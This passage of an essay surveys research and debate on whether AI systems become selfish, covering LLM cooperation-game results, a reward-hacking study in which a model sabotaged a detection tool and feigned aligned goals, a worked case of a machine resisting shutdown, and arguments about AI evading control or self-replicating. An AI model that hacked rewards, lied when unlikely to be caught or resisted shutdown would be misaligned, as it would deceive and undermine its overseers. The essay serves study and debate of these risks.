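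20 − c + 1.6 × (total given) / 7.

Each token in the pool returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the player who gave it. The giver therefore loses 0.77 of a token, while the seven players together gain 0.6.

| What the players do | Result for each player who gives 20 | Result for each player who gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All seven give 20 | 32 | – |
| Six give 20 and one gives nothing | 27.4 | 47.4 |
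| Nobody gives anything | – | 20 |

A player does best in that round by giving nothing, whatever the others do. If everyone gives nothing, each player gets 20 tokens when they could have had 32. This outcome is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and it is the answer in economics textbooks.

The players could also join a group whose members received another 20 tokens each and could spend them on rewarding or punishing one another. Each punishment token cost the punisher 1 and the target 3. If all seven joined and the other six gave everything, a player would gain 15.4 tokens by giving nothing. One punishment token from each of the other six would take away 18, leaving the free-rider worse off. But punishing also costs the punisher tokens, so each player would rather leave it to someone else.

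| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share of contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The o1 and o3 models are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and all of them gave less on average than any other model. People in the experiment on which the researchers based the game gave 18.3. But o3-mini gave more at a higher reasoning setting, which we wouldn't expect if reasoning always made models selfish.

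*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared five families of models in a simpler version of the game. Four players each had 100 points and either gave them all or kept them. The pool was doubled and split equally among the four, so a player who gave 100 points got 50 of them back. Each model made the choice 100 times.

| Models compared | Gave, without reasoning | Gave, with reasoning |
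|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 99% | 93% |
| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking off and on | 64% | 0% |

Over ten rounds, four copies of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points and four copies of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 did better than its partners in the early rounds by taking advantage of their contributions, and they then contributed less.

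### Reasoning or training?

Training on task rewards may wear away a concern for others that models pick up from human text, but Li and Shirado's results suggest this is not the full explanation. When they told GPT-4o to write out its reasoning in 15 steps before choosing, the share of trials in which it gave its points fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut the rate by 57.7%. The model's weights were the same throughout, so additional training cannot have caused either drop.

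The table's rows for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B each compare one model with extended thinking off and on, so the training is the same in both columns. Extended thinking lowered Qwen3's figure from 64% to zero but barely changed Claude's. The other three rows compare separate models, which may differ in their data and other training as well as in whether they reason.

A model that reasons at length about a familiar game may also give the textbook answer, as it would in an exam. In one of the runs by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, o1-mini wrote that giving nothing would maximise its payoff. The model had no use for the tokens, and its choice deprived nobody of anything they needed. Its refusal is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a person in need, and Llama's generosity is equally weak evidence of kindness. Li and Shirado also labelled the generous choice Option A every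 time, so a model that tended to choose A would have looked generous.

### Results from later models

Reasoning models released since then have been more cooperative. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better if they cooperate than if neither does. Claude 4.6 cooperated in 57% of rounds, GPT-5.2 in 54% and Gemini 3 in 52%. The older models without extended reasoning ranged from 43% for GPT-4o to 57% for Claude 3.5.

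The newer models distinguished more sharply between partners, cooperating 91% of the time with generous ones and 18% with exploitative ones. They always cooperated in a different game where cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does, while the older models did so about 60% of the time. Some of the older models' apparent selfishness may therefore have been confusion. De Melo and colleagues caution that the two generations differ in many ways besides reasoning.

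The last round reveals the most about final goals because cooperating then cannot bring any future benefit. Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.2 had similar overall cooperation rates, but with a generous partner, Claude 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected, as if it had cooperated earlier only for the future benefit.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found the same contrast in games of ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round but never in the tenth, when Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. Affonso suggests that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, but says it may only have failed to reason backwards from the last round. Copying the partner's previous move would look similar, and Opus 4.6 came close to doing that, cooperating 93% of the time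 after its partner cooperated and under 5% after its partner defected.

Cooperation among Affonso's 25 models ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer accounted for more of the variation than its reasoning ability, size or generation did. Extended thinking made little difference when he compared versions of the same model. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39% of the time in one version and 40% in the other, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. The range across all 25 models is less reliable than these comparisons, because the most capable models faced only scripted opponents, while the smaller ones also played each other.

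Comparing finished models can't show which part of training changed them. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested seven families of small open models at successive stages of training. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds and could see up to 40 past rounds. The base version of DeepSeekMath contributed to the common pool 99% of the time. That fell to 36% after training on example answers and to 4% after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

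Reinforcement learning moved DeepSeekMath towards the choice with the highest individual payoff, rather than making it uncooperative in general. In a game where contributing benefits a player as long as enough others also contribute, its contribution rate fell only from 82% to 75%. The base model's 99% rate is also poor evidence that it was ever kind, since it hardly changed when the researchers altered how much a player gave up by contributing.

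A second model family, Nemotron-Cascade, gave a different result. Averaged over five games, it cooperated 53% of the time after training to follow instructions, and stayed between 52% and 54% through later reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and software repair. So task rewards can make a model play more selfishly, but they don't always, and the rest of its training seems to matter a great deal. These games don't test Byrnes's main claim, that rewards for results will not create a concern for approval in a system that lacks one, because every model in them had already learned from people.

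### When cheating earns the reward

An automatic score can leave out kindness, and a flawed one can also reward cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks they had chosen from Anthropic's own training because cheating was possible on them. One trick was to make the program stop early with a signal that all the tests had passed.

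The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that no task had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Further training on human preferences made it behave well in ordinary conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

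In another version, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It cheated just as readily, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The cheating earned the same reward in both versions, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. The likely reason is that cheating suggests a bad character only when it is forbidden. Byrnes's robot, which learns only what earns reward, is therefore an incomplete picture of a language model, because what a language model has learned from people affects what it learns from a reward.

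### Are human ratings a social pressure?

Task rewards are only part of post-training, and other parts do involve some social pressure. One network scores answers by predicting which ones people would choose, so it supplies the reaction they would probably have had. Developers also use written principles that a model can judge answers against, much as parents and teachers state rules.

Ratings even follow the same arithmetic as reputation. Suppose a model has failed at a task. Raters approve of an honest admission 60% of the time. They approve of a confident false answer 90% of the time if they don't spot the falsehood, and never if they do. If q is the chance that they spot it, lying earns more approval whenever

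0.9(1 − q) > 0.6,

which means whenever q is less than 1/3. In Nowak's model of reputation, with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, cheats also prosper when others recognise them less than a third of the time. Raters can therefore favour honesty if they catch enough lies. But among animals, the ability to detect cheats can evolve alongside the ability to cheat. During training the model improves while the raters stay much the same, so the chance of catching it may fall.

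In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the effect of preference training varied between model families. It raised contributions to the common pool from 54% to 89% in the Zephyr family and lowered them from 38% to 30% in the Tülu family. The last of the three main training stages used preferences in most of the seven families. Averaged over all seven, this stage raised contributions by 8.6 percentage points in single decisions but lowered them by 0.8 points in repeated play, with wide variation between families. One possible reason for the difference is that raters mostly judge one answer at a time, so models learn little from their ratings about how to treat a partner over many rounds.

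Byrnes's objection still applies to ratings. The scoring network scores the answer, not the plan behind it, so it can reward a model for seeming helpful. Developers could also score the reasoning a model writes down, which would come closer to rewarding thoughts, but the model might then learn to leave unwelcome plans out of what it writes.

Ratings also differ from the pressures that favoured cooperation in animals. Selection favours helping relatives only if the help benefits them. A rating doesn't depend on the rater's welfare in this way, so bad advice that pleases the rater as much as good advice earns the same reward. When partners meet repeatedly, one that cheats loses the help the other would have given later. A model that gets a low mark loses no future help from the rater, and its next question may come from someone else.

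The balance of power is different too. Animals that trade favours can usually hurt each other by refusing. During a model's training, developers have all the power. After release, a sufficiently capable model might have more power than the people it serves. If it had learned only to earn high scores, it would then have little reason to treat them well. Byrnes has a similar worry about approval among unequals.

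Ratings could do better than natural selection in one respect. Reciprocity gives an animal no reason to help those who can never repay it, but raters can reward a model for being considerate to them. It would still be unclear whether the model cares about them or about the rating, which is the same question Byrnes raised about the robot and its owner.

Training a model among other agents would bring back some of the missing conditions. Partners could remember one another, refuse to help cheats and pass on reputations. Li and Shirado cite earlier research in which artificial agents learned to cooperate under certain conditions. But the partners would usually be other AI systems, and a model could learn from them to deal fairly only with those able to retaliate. It might then treat people unfairly, since many of the people it later met would be unable to retaliate.

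## Would engineered minds be free of evolved selfishness?

Natural selection gave animals rivalry, deceit and fear of death as well as sympathy. If evolved minds are a biased sample, wars and pecking orders are as weak a guide to engineered minds as friendship is. Someone who doubts that a clever machine will be kind because every kind mind we know of evolved can't cite Roman emperors as evidence that it will want to rule, since the emperors' minds evolved too.

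### Pinker and LeCun on the wish to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker applied this reasoning to hostile drives in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where he accused people who predict AI dystopias of projecting a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He expanded on it in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, so the goal has to come from somewhere else. Human reasoning came bundled with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because it evolved by natural selection, which is a competitive process. He thinks that fearing enslavement by a clever machine is like fearing that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle. He adds that a designed system could just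 as easily resemble the shmoos in Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which barbecue themselves for people to eat.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to dominate. Their best evidence is that female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. The two sexes presumably differ little in intelligence, so something else must explain the fighting, and Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone.

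The elephants are good evidence that intelligence doesn't automatically bring a wish to dominate. But Pinker, Zador and LeCun separate intelligence from goals, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis does, and this gives no more reason to expect selfless minds than domineering ones. Zador and LeCun say that an AI's intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it. This assumes that developers can set those goals, which doesn't follow from the absence of natural selection. Their argument is also weaker for language models, which may have learned something like a wish to survive from human writing.

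### Why an agent that doesn't value its life might protect it

Bostrom accepts that an artificial agent might not value its own survival. He argues that it would often have a reason to protect itself anyway, because it can usually do more to achieve its goal if it still exists in the future.

Suppose a machine wants only for someone to count the grains of sand on Boracay. If it keeps running, the count has a 90% chance of being finished. If its operators switch it off, there is a 10% chance that someone else will finish the count. The machine could try to prevent the shutdown, with a 50% chance of success. If it failed, the operators would switch it off and abandon the project.

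| What the machine does | Chance that the count is finished |
|---|---|
| Accepts shutdown, and nobody replaces it | 10% |
| Resists shutdown | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 0% = 45% |
| Accepts shutdown, and a better machine replaces it | 95% |

The machine has a reason to resist being shut down if nothing will replace it, and a reason to accept being shut down if a better machine will. An animal that feared death would resist in both cases.

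Bostrom thinks that for software that can copy itself, keeping the same goal would matter more than keeping any particular copy running. The sand-counter might let its operators delete it if other copies remained, but resist an update that changed its goal to counting seashells. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro calls such reasons "drives", a term Bostrom dislikes. People fill in tax returns because it saves them trouble, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

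Pinker and LeCun's argument is about final goals, so it does not rule out self-protection as a means to another goal. An engineered mind could be free of envy, spite and pride and still resist being switched off. Even Floreano and Keller's simple robots evolved to recharge their batteries without any reward for it.

Such a mind might also cooperate when it benefited from doing so, but the less people could resist, the more it would gain by taking things from them instead.

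In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, published by Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry rejects instrumental convergence. He thinks it assumes goals that apply at all times and in all situations, as animals' goals tend to because animals must stay alive to reproduce. Developers could instead give an AI conditional goals, which it pursues only while it is running and subject to further instructions. An AI counting grains of sand with such a goal would have no reason to resist being told to stop, because finishing the count would no longer be its goal.

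That would work if developers could install exactly the goal they wanted. In practice they reward behaviour, and a model whose goal is to obey instructions will often behave like one whose goal is to finish its tasks. Boudry also observes that no chess program resists being unplugged when it is about to win. But a chess program represents only the game, so it cannot connect being unplugged with losing. This makes it poor evidence about a system that can read emails about its own replacement.

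Instrumental convergence therefore depends on the agent having a goal that shutdown would hinder, enough understanding to see this, some chance of preventing shutdown, and no other goal that outweighs the first. Bostrom expects many intelligent agents to meet these conditions, but his argument does not show how many of the systems people build will do so.

### Heylighen's case that AI has no drives of its own

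Heylighen argues that language models have acquired preferences but no inherent values. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself from food and other resources, or it dies. Natural selection turned this need into drives. A language model produces text for people, and its goals come from their requests. It relies on data centre staff to keep the electricity on, and would stop if the power failed.

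Heylighen also notes that people select AI systems for usefulness, and he thinks this leads the systems to flatter users rather than try to rule them. A model's values come from human authors, who usually condemn murder and seldom publish plans for it, so ethical answers are more probable continuations of most texts. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they learn what people consider good along with what people believe to be true.

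Even if a system's goals come from its users, as he argues, it can still have an instrumental reason to protect itself, because a shutdown can make those goals harder to achieve. The data-centre example fits a question-answering model better than it fits an agent that runs for days and manages the servers it runs on.

Heylighen also objects that an agent could never calculate everything relevant to a single overriding goal. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game could go in 30⁶⁰ ways, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. The real world has no such limits. A machine trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider every person, as well as hurricanes, rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds. It would also have to consider how its solutions interact. For example, replacing wood with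 metal to keep out termites increases the risk of rust.

Researchers call this difficulty the frame problem. Heylighen says living things avoid it by using many separate values to decide what deserves attention, while language models do so by going straight to plausible continuations. He thinks a model designing a paperclip factory would never suggest using people as raw material, because nothing it had learned would make that a plausible next step.

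Instrumental convergence only requires an agent to notice some obstacles, so it is compatible with the calculations showing that no agent can find and remove them all. Dictators jail rivals without listing every possible threat, and AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without examining 10⁸⁸ games. Unforeseeable obstacles can also strengthen the case for gathering resources. People save money partly because they don't know what will go wrong, and money helps with many problems.

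Heylighen is more convincing when he argues that a system with many learned values is unlikely to behave like one with a single rule. But he allows an exception for a model that might have read about Bostrom's paperclip machine, and in the test by Marks and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 named making paperclips as its secret goal. Reinforcement learning also favours steps that work, whether or not a human author would find them plausible. The more developers use it, the less we can rely on human writing to keep harmful plans from arising.

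### Could natural selection act on AI systems?

Heylighen, Pinker and LeCun all assume that AI systems do not evolve by natural selection. Boudry thinks this is the assumption to worry about. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he calls natural selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and notes that it works in computers as well as in living things.

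In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI development already meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection or soon will. AI systems vary because companies adapt them to different tasks. New systems resemble old ones because developers reuse designs, data and code. Some systems spread further than others because people copy what succeeds. Hendrycks stresses that none of this requires parents and offspring. For instance, Microsoft gave up on Internet Explorer and later built a browser on the same technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's features spread to a rival product.

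He then asks which traits would spread. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable and safe. On average it will probably earn more, so other companies will copy it. Or suppose one system is easy to switch off, while a company's daily work depends so heavily on another that switching it off would be expensive. After a round of cuts, the second system is more likely to remain, even if nobody intended this and the system has no wish to survive.

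Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often to the detriment of others. He applies the word to lions that kill other males' cubs, and says an AI that takes someone's job is often selfish in this sense. His argument is therefore primarily about behaviour, although a final goal of self-preservation could spread in the same way if it produced such behaviour.

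Hendrycks also doubts that AI development will favour altruism towards people, and Hamilton's rule suggests one reason. Two copies of the same program have a relatedness of 1, so selection would favour one helping the other whenever the benefit exceeded the cost. The program's relatedness to people is zero, so natural selection could produce AI systems that make sacrifices for their own copies but help people only when they get something in return.

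Hendrycks argues that competition is already eroding safety, citing the shift from programs such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose explicit rules people could inspect, to neural networks that nobody fully understands. This shift shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that AI systems have become more selfish.

### Breeding or natural selection?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but they note that cocker spaniels, which people breed, meet them too. They accuse Hendrycks of using two definitions of natural selection. The conditions he takes from Lewontin are broad enough to include breeding by people, but his prediction of selfishness is based on what happens when nobody chooses which variants reproduce.

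They separate the two using a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be Darwinian to varying degrees along several dimensions. Three of the differences they discuss matter most here.

| | Typical natural selection | AI development so far |
|---|---|---|
| What decides which variants spread | Survival and reproduction, with nobody choosing | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |
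| How variants differ | Mostly by small random changes | Often by large, deliberate changes |
| Where new variants get their traits | A few parents | Many earlier systems, including competitors' |

They consider the first difference the most important, and compare AI development to domestication, in which people control reproduction and have often bred dogs for obedience. GPT-4's developers decided what to build next. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself and competing with other models.

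An AI system that is "domesticated" in Boudry and Friederich's sense can still be dangerous, because the traits that spread depend on what the breeders want. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

Market competition does not have to erode safety either. Boudry and Friederich note that flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers, regulators and courts punished dangerous airlines. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But such punishment depends on people noticing the failure, as everyone does with a plane crash, and users may be satisfied with a model that misleads them.

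Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to understand than aircraft, but reply that breeders managed for centuries without knowing about genes. They also mention that some new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. Breeders did not want this, so controlling reproduction does not always prevent dangerous traits.

An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich object that this is nearly circular as an explanation of selfishness, because the AI must already be selfish to have a reason to hide. They add that a Darwinian explanation would require selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Their objection works against the claim that natural selection first produced the selfishness. But the AI's first motive to hide could be instrumental, and Boudry and Friederich don't discuss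 instrumental convergence in their paper.

They do agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision, natural selection could make them selfish and hard to switch off.

### The exchange in PNAS

In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and AI researcher Steels argued that this danger may be close. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) had made a similar distinction between programs that an experimenter selects and copies and programs that copy themselves, as in Tierra.

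Müller and his co-authors think breeding could fail even while people remain in charge. They argue, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, that animal breeders selected for traits that did not affect human control, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive people and escape. The contrast is too sharp, since the breeders of the Siberian foxes selected for tameness, and AI developers also reward obedience. But the fox breeders were not also trying to make their animals as clever as possible.

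In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that decades of selection for skill have not made chess computers harder to control. But chess computers have no information about the people who operate them, so greater skill at chess gives them no way to escape their control.

The biologists also warn that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose two kinds of selfish AI system each produce 5% more copies per generation than honest systems, and people catch and delete half of the first kind but only 2% of the second.

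| Kind of selfish system | Growth relative to honest systems, per generation | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to catch | 1.05 × 0.50 = 0.525 | Practically none left |
| Hard to catch | 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029 | About 17 times as common |

Catching 5% of the second kind would be enough to make it decline, so breeders can overcome a small advantage if they detect enough of the systems that have it. The number of generations also matters. If developers release a few models a year, 100 generations will take decades, but programs that copy themselves could go through that many very quickly.

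Much of the disagreement is about who counts as a breeder. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and Müller and his co-authors think the result looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers and dog owners also bred animals without central control, and that their different preferences produced many breeds. If someone breeds an AI to be addictive or to evade filters, he blames that person's intentions, as he would blame a tobacco company for its cigarettes.

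This reply overlooks what Darwin called unconscious selection, in which people change a breed without intending to. If users keep returning to assistants that flatter them, flattery will spread even if those users would rather have honest advice. And if someone deliberately bred a model to evade filters, it would be well prepared to operate without supervision.

Müller and his co-authors also say that some current methods are gradually becoming more like an ecosystem. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to write new versions of them, and tests the results. Boudry objects that people chose the tests, which mainly measure how well an agent fixes bugs and solves coding problems. He seems right about this example, because the biologists themselves define breeding as selection by criteria that people set.

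Boudry also published a commentary in PNAS, agreeing that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but calling Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's assessment of how close it is "overstated". In *Reply to Boudry*, published in July 2026, they argue that evaluators judge complex systems by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which systems exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies.

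The copying experiments are the most important evidence in the reply, because reproduction outside human control is what Boudry and Friederich mean by going feral. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but say it makes a transition to uncontrolled evolution possible. To evolve, the copies would also need heritable differences that affected how well they spread. Most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating, so they do not evolve by themselves.

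The reply also relies on the precautionary principle. Müller and colleagues say that when the possibilities experts take seriously include the collapse of society, governments should act on the worst one. This may be a good reason to regulate early, but it doesn't make the danger more likely. They had also warned of a "Wuhan moment" for AI. Boudry objected that the coronavirus had a long history of evolution in the wild, which AI lacks. Müller and colleagues answer that they were comparing the warnings, since people knew how such diseases could reach humans and could have regulated more strictly.

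Boudry expects that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or through malice. He compares this to computer viruses. Some of them rewrite their own code, but defenders have held them in check for decades. A reader of his essay added that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them, so feral AI might start out fairly docile. The biologists, however, point out that the rabies virus, which has no intelligence, manipulates mammals, so evolving AI could be dangerous well before it matched human abilities.

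Boudry and Friederich suggest that highly intelligent AI systems would direct their own evolution, so natural selection would matter less. That could prevent the slow build-up of selfishness that Hendrycks fears. But systems that designed their successors would choose traits that suited their own goals, so this is reassuring only if those goals are already good for people.

### What would prove each side wrong

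The claims in this dispute predict different things, although some of the observations would be hard to make.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A wish to dominate comes from evolution (Pinker, Zador and LeCun) | A system with no human data and no history of natural selection seeks power over others even when this doesn't help with its task |
| Agents with many different goals will protect themselves (Bostrom) | Capable agents regularly accept shutdown without training to do so, although they understand that it will ruin their goals and could prevent it |
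| Language models lack drives of their own (Heylighen) | Models gather resources or avoid shutdown across unrelated tasks, with nothing in the task or the story to suggest it |
| Competition favours selfish AI (Hendrycks) | Deceptive and uncontrollable systems keep losing ground in a competitive market |
| Selection under human control need not produce selfishness (Boudry and Friederich) | Selfishness builds up over many generations although developers try to select against it |
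| Breeding for ability may erode control (Müller and colleagues) | Control remains reliable as ability rises, even in tests that the systems cannot recognise |

Boudry argues that for deception to evolve by Darwinian selection, deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, pass on their deceptiveness, and benefit from it in the environment where they are selected. He thinks the opposite is happening, because companies retrain models that deceive people and newer models score better on alignment tests. But scores would also improve if models were being selected for passing the tests rather than for being aligned.

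It would also help to know when AI systems have started to evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking five things:

- whether a system can create new copies or instances of itself;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code carry over to later versions;
- whether it can vary, for instance by rewriting itself;
- whether rewards, markets or evading control favour some versions over others;
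- whether it has access to the outside world, such as through a browser or cloud servers.

They also want developers to record each system's lineage. These records could show whether a trait spread because developers chose it or despite their choices.

Under a stricter test in *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, computers can evolve into humans' successors only if they replicate completely without human help and keep getting better at it. AI systems are far from passing this test, because people still make their chips and run the power stations. But the test may be too strict for judging danger, since biological viruses evolve even though they can't reproduce without their hosts' cells.
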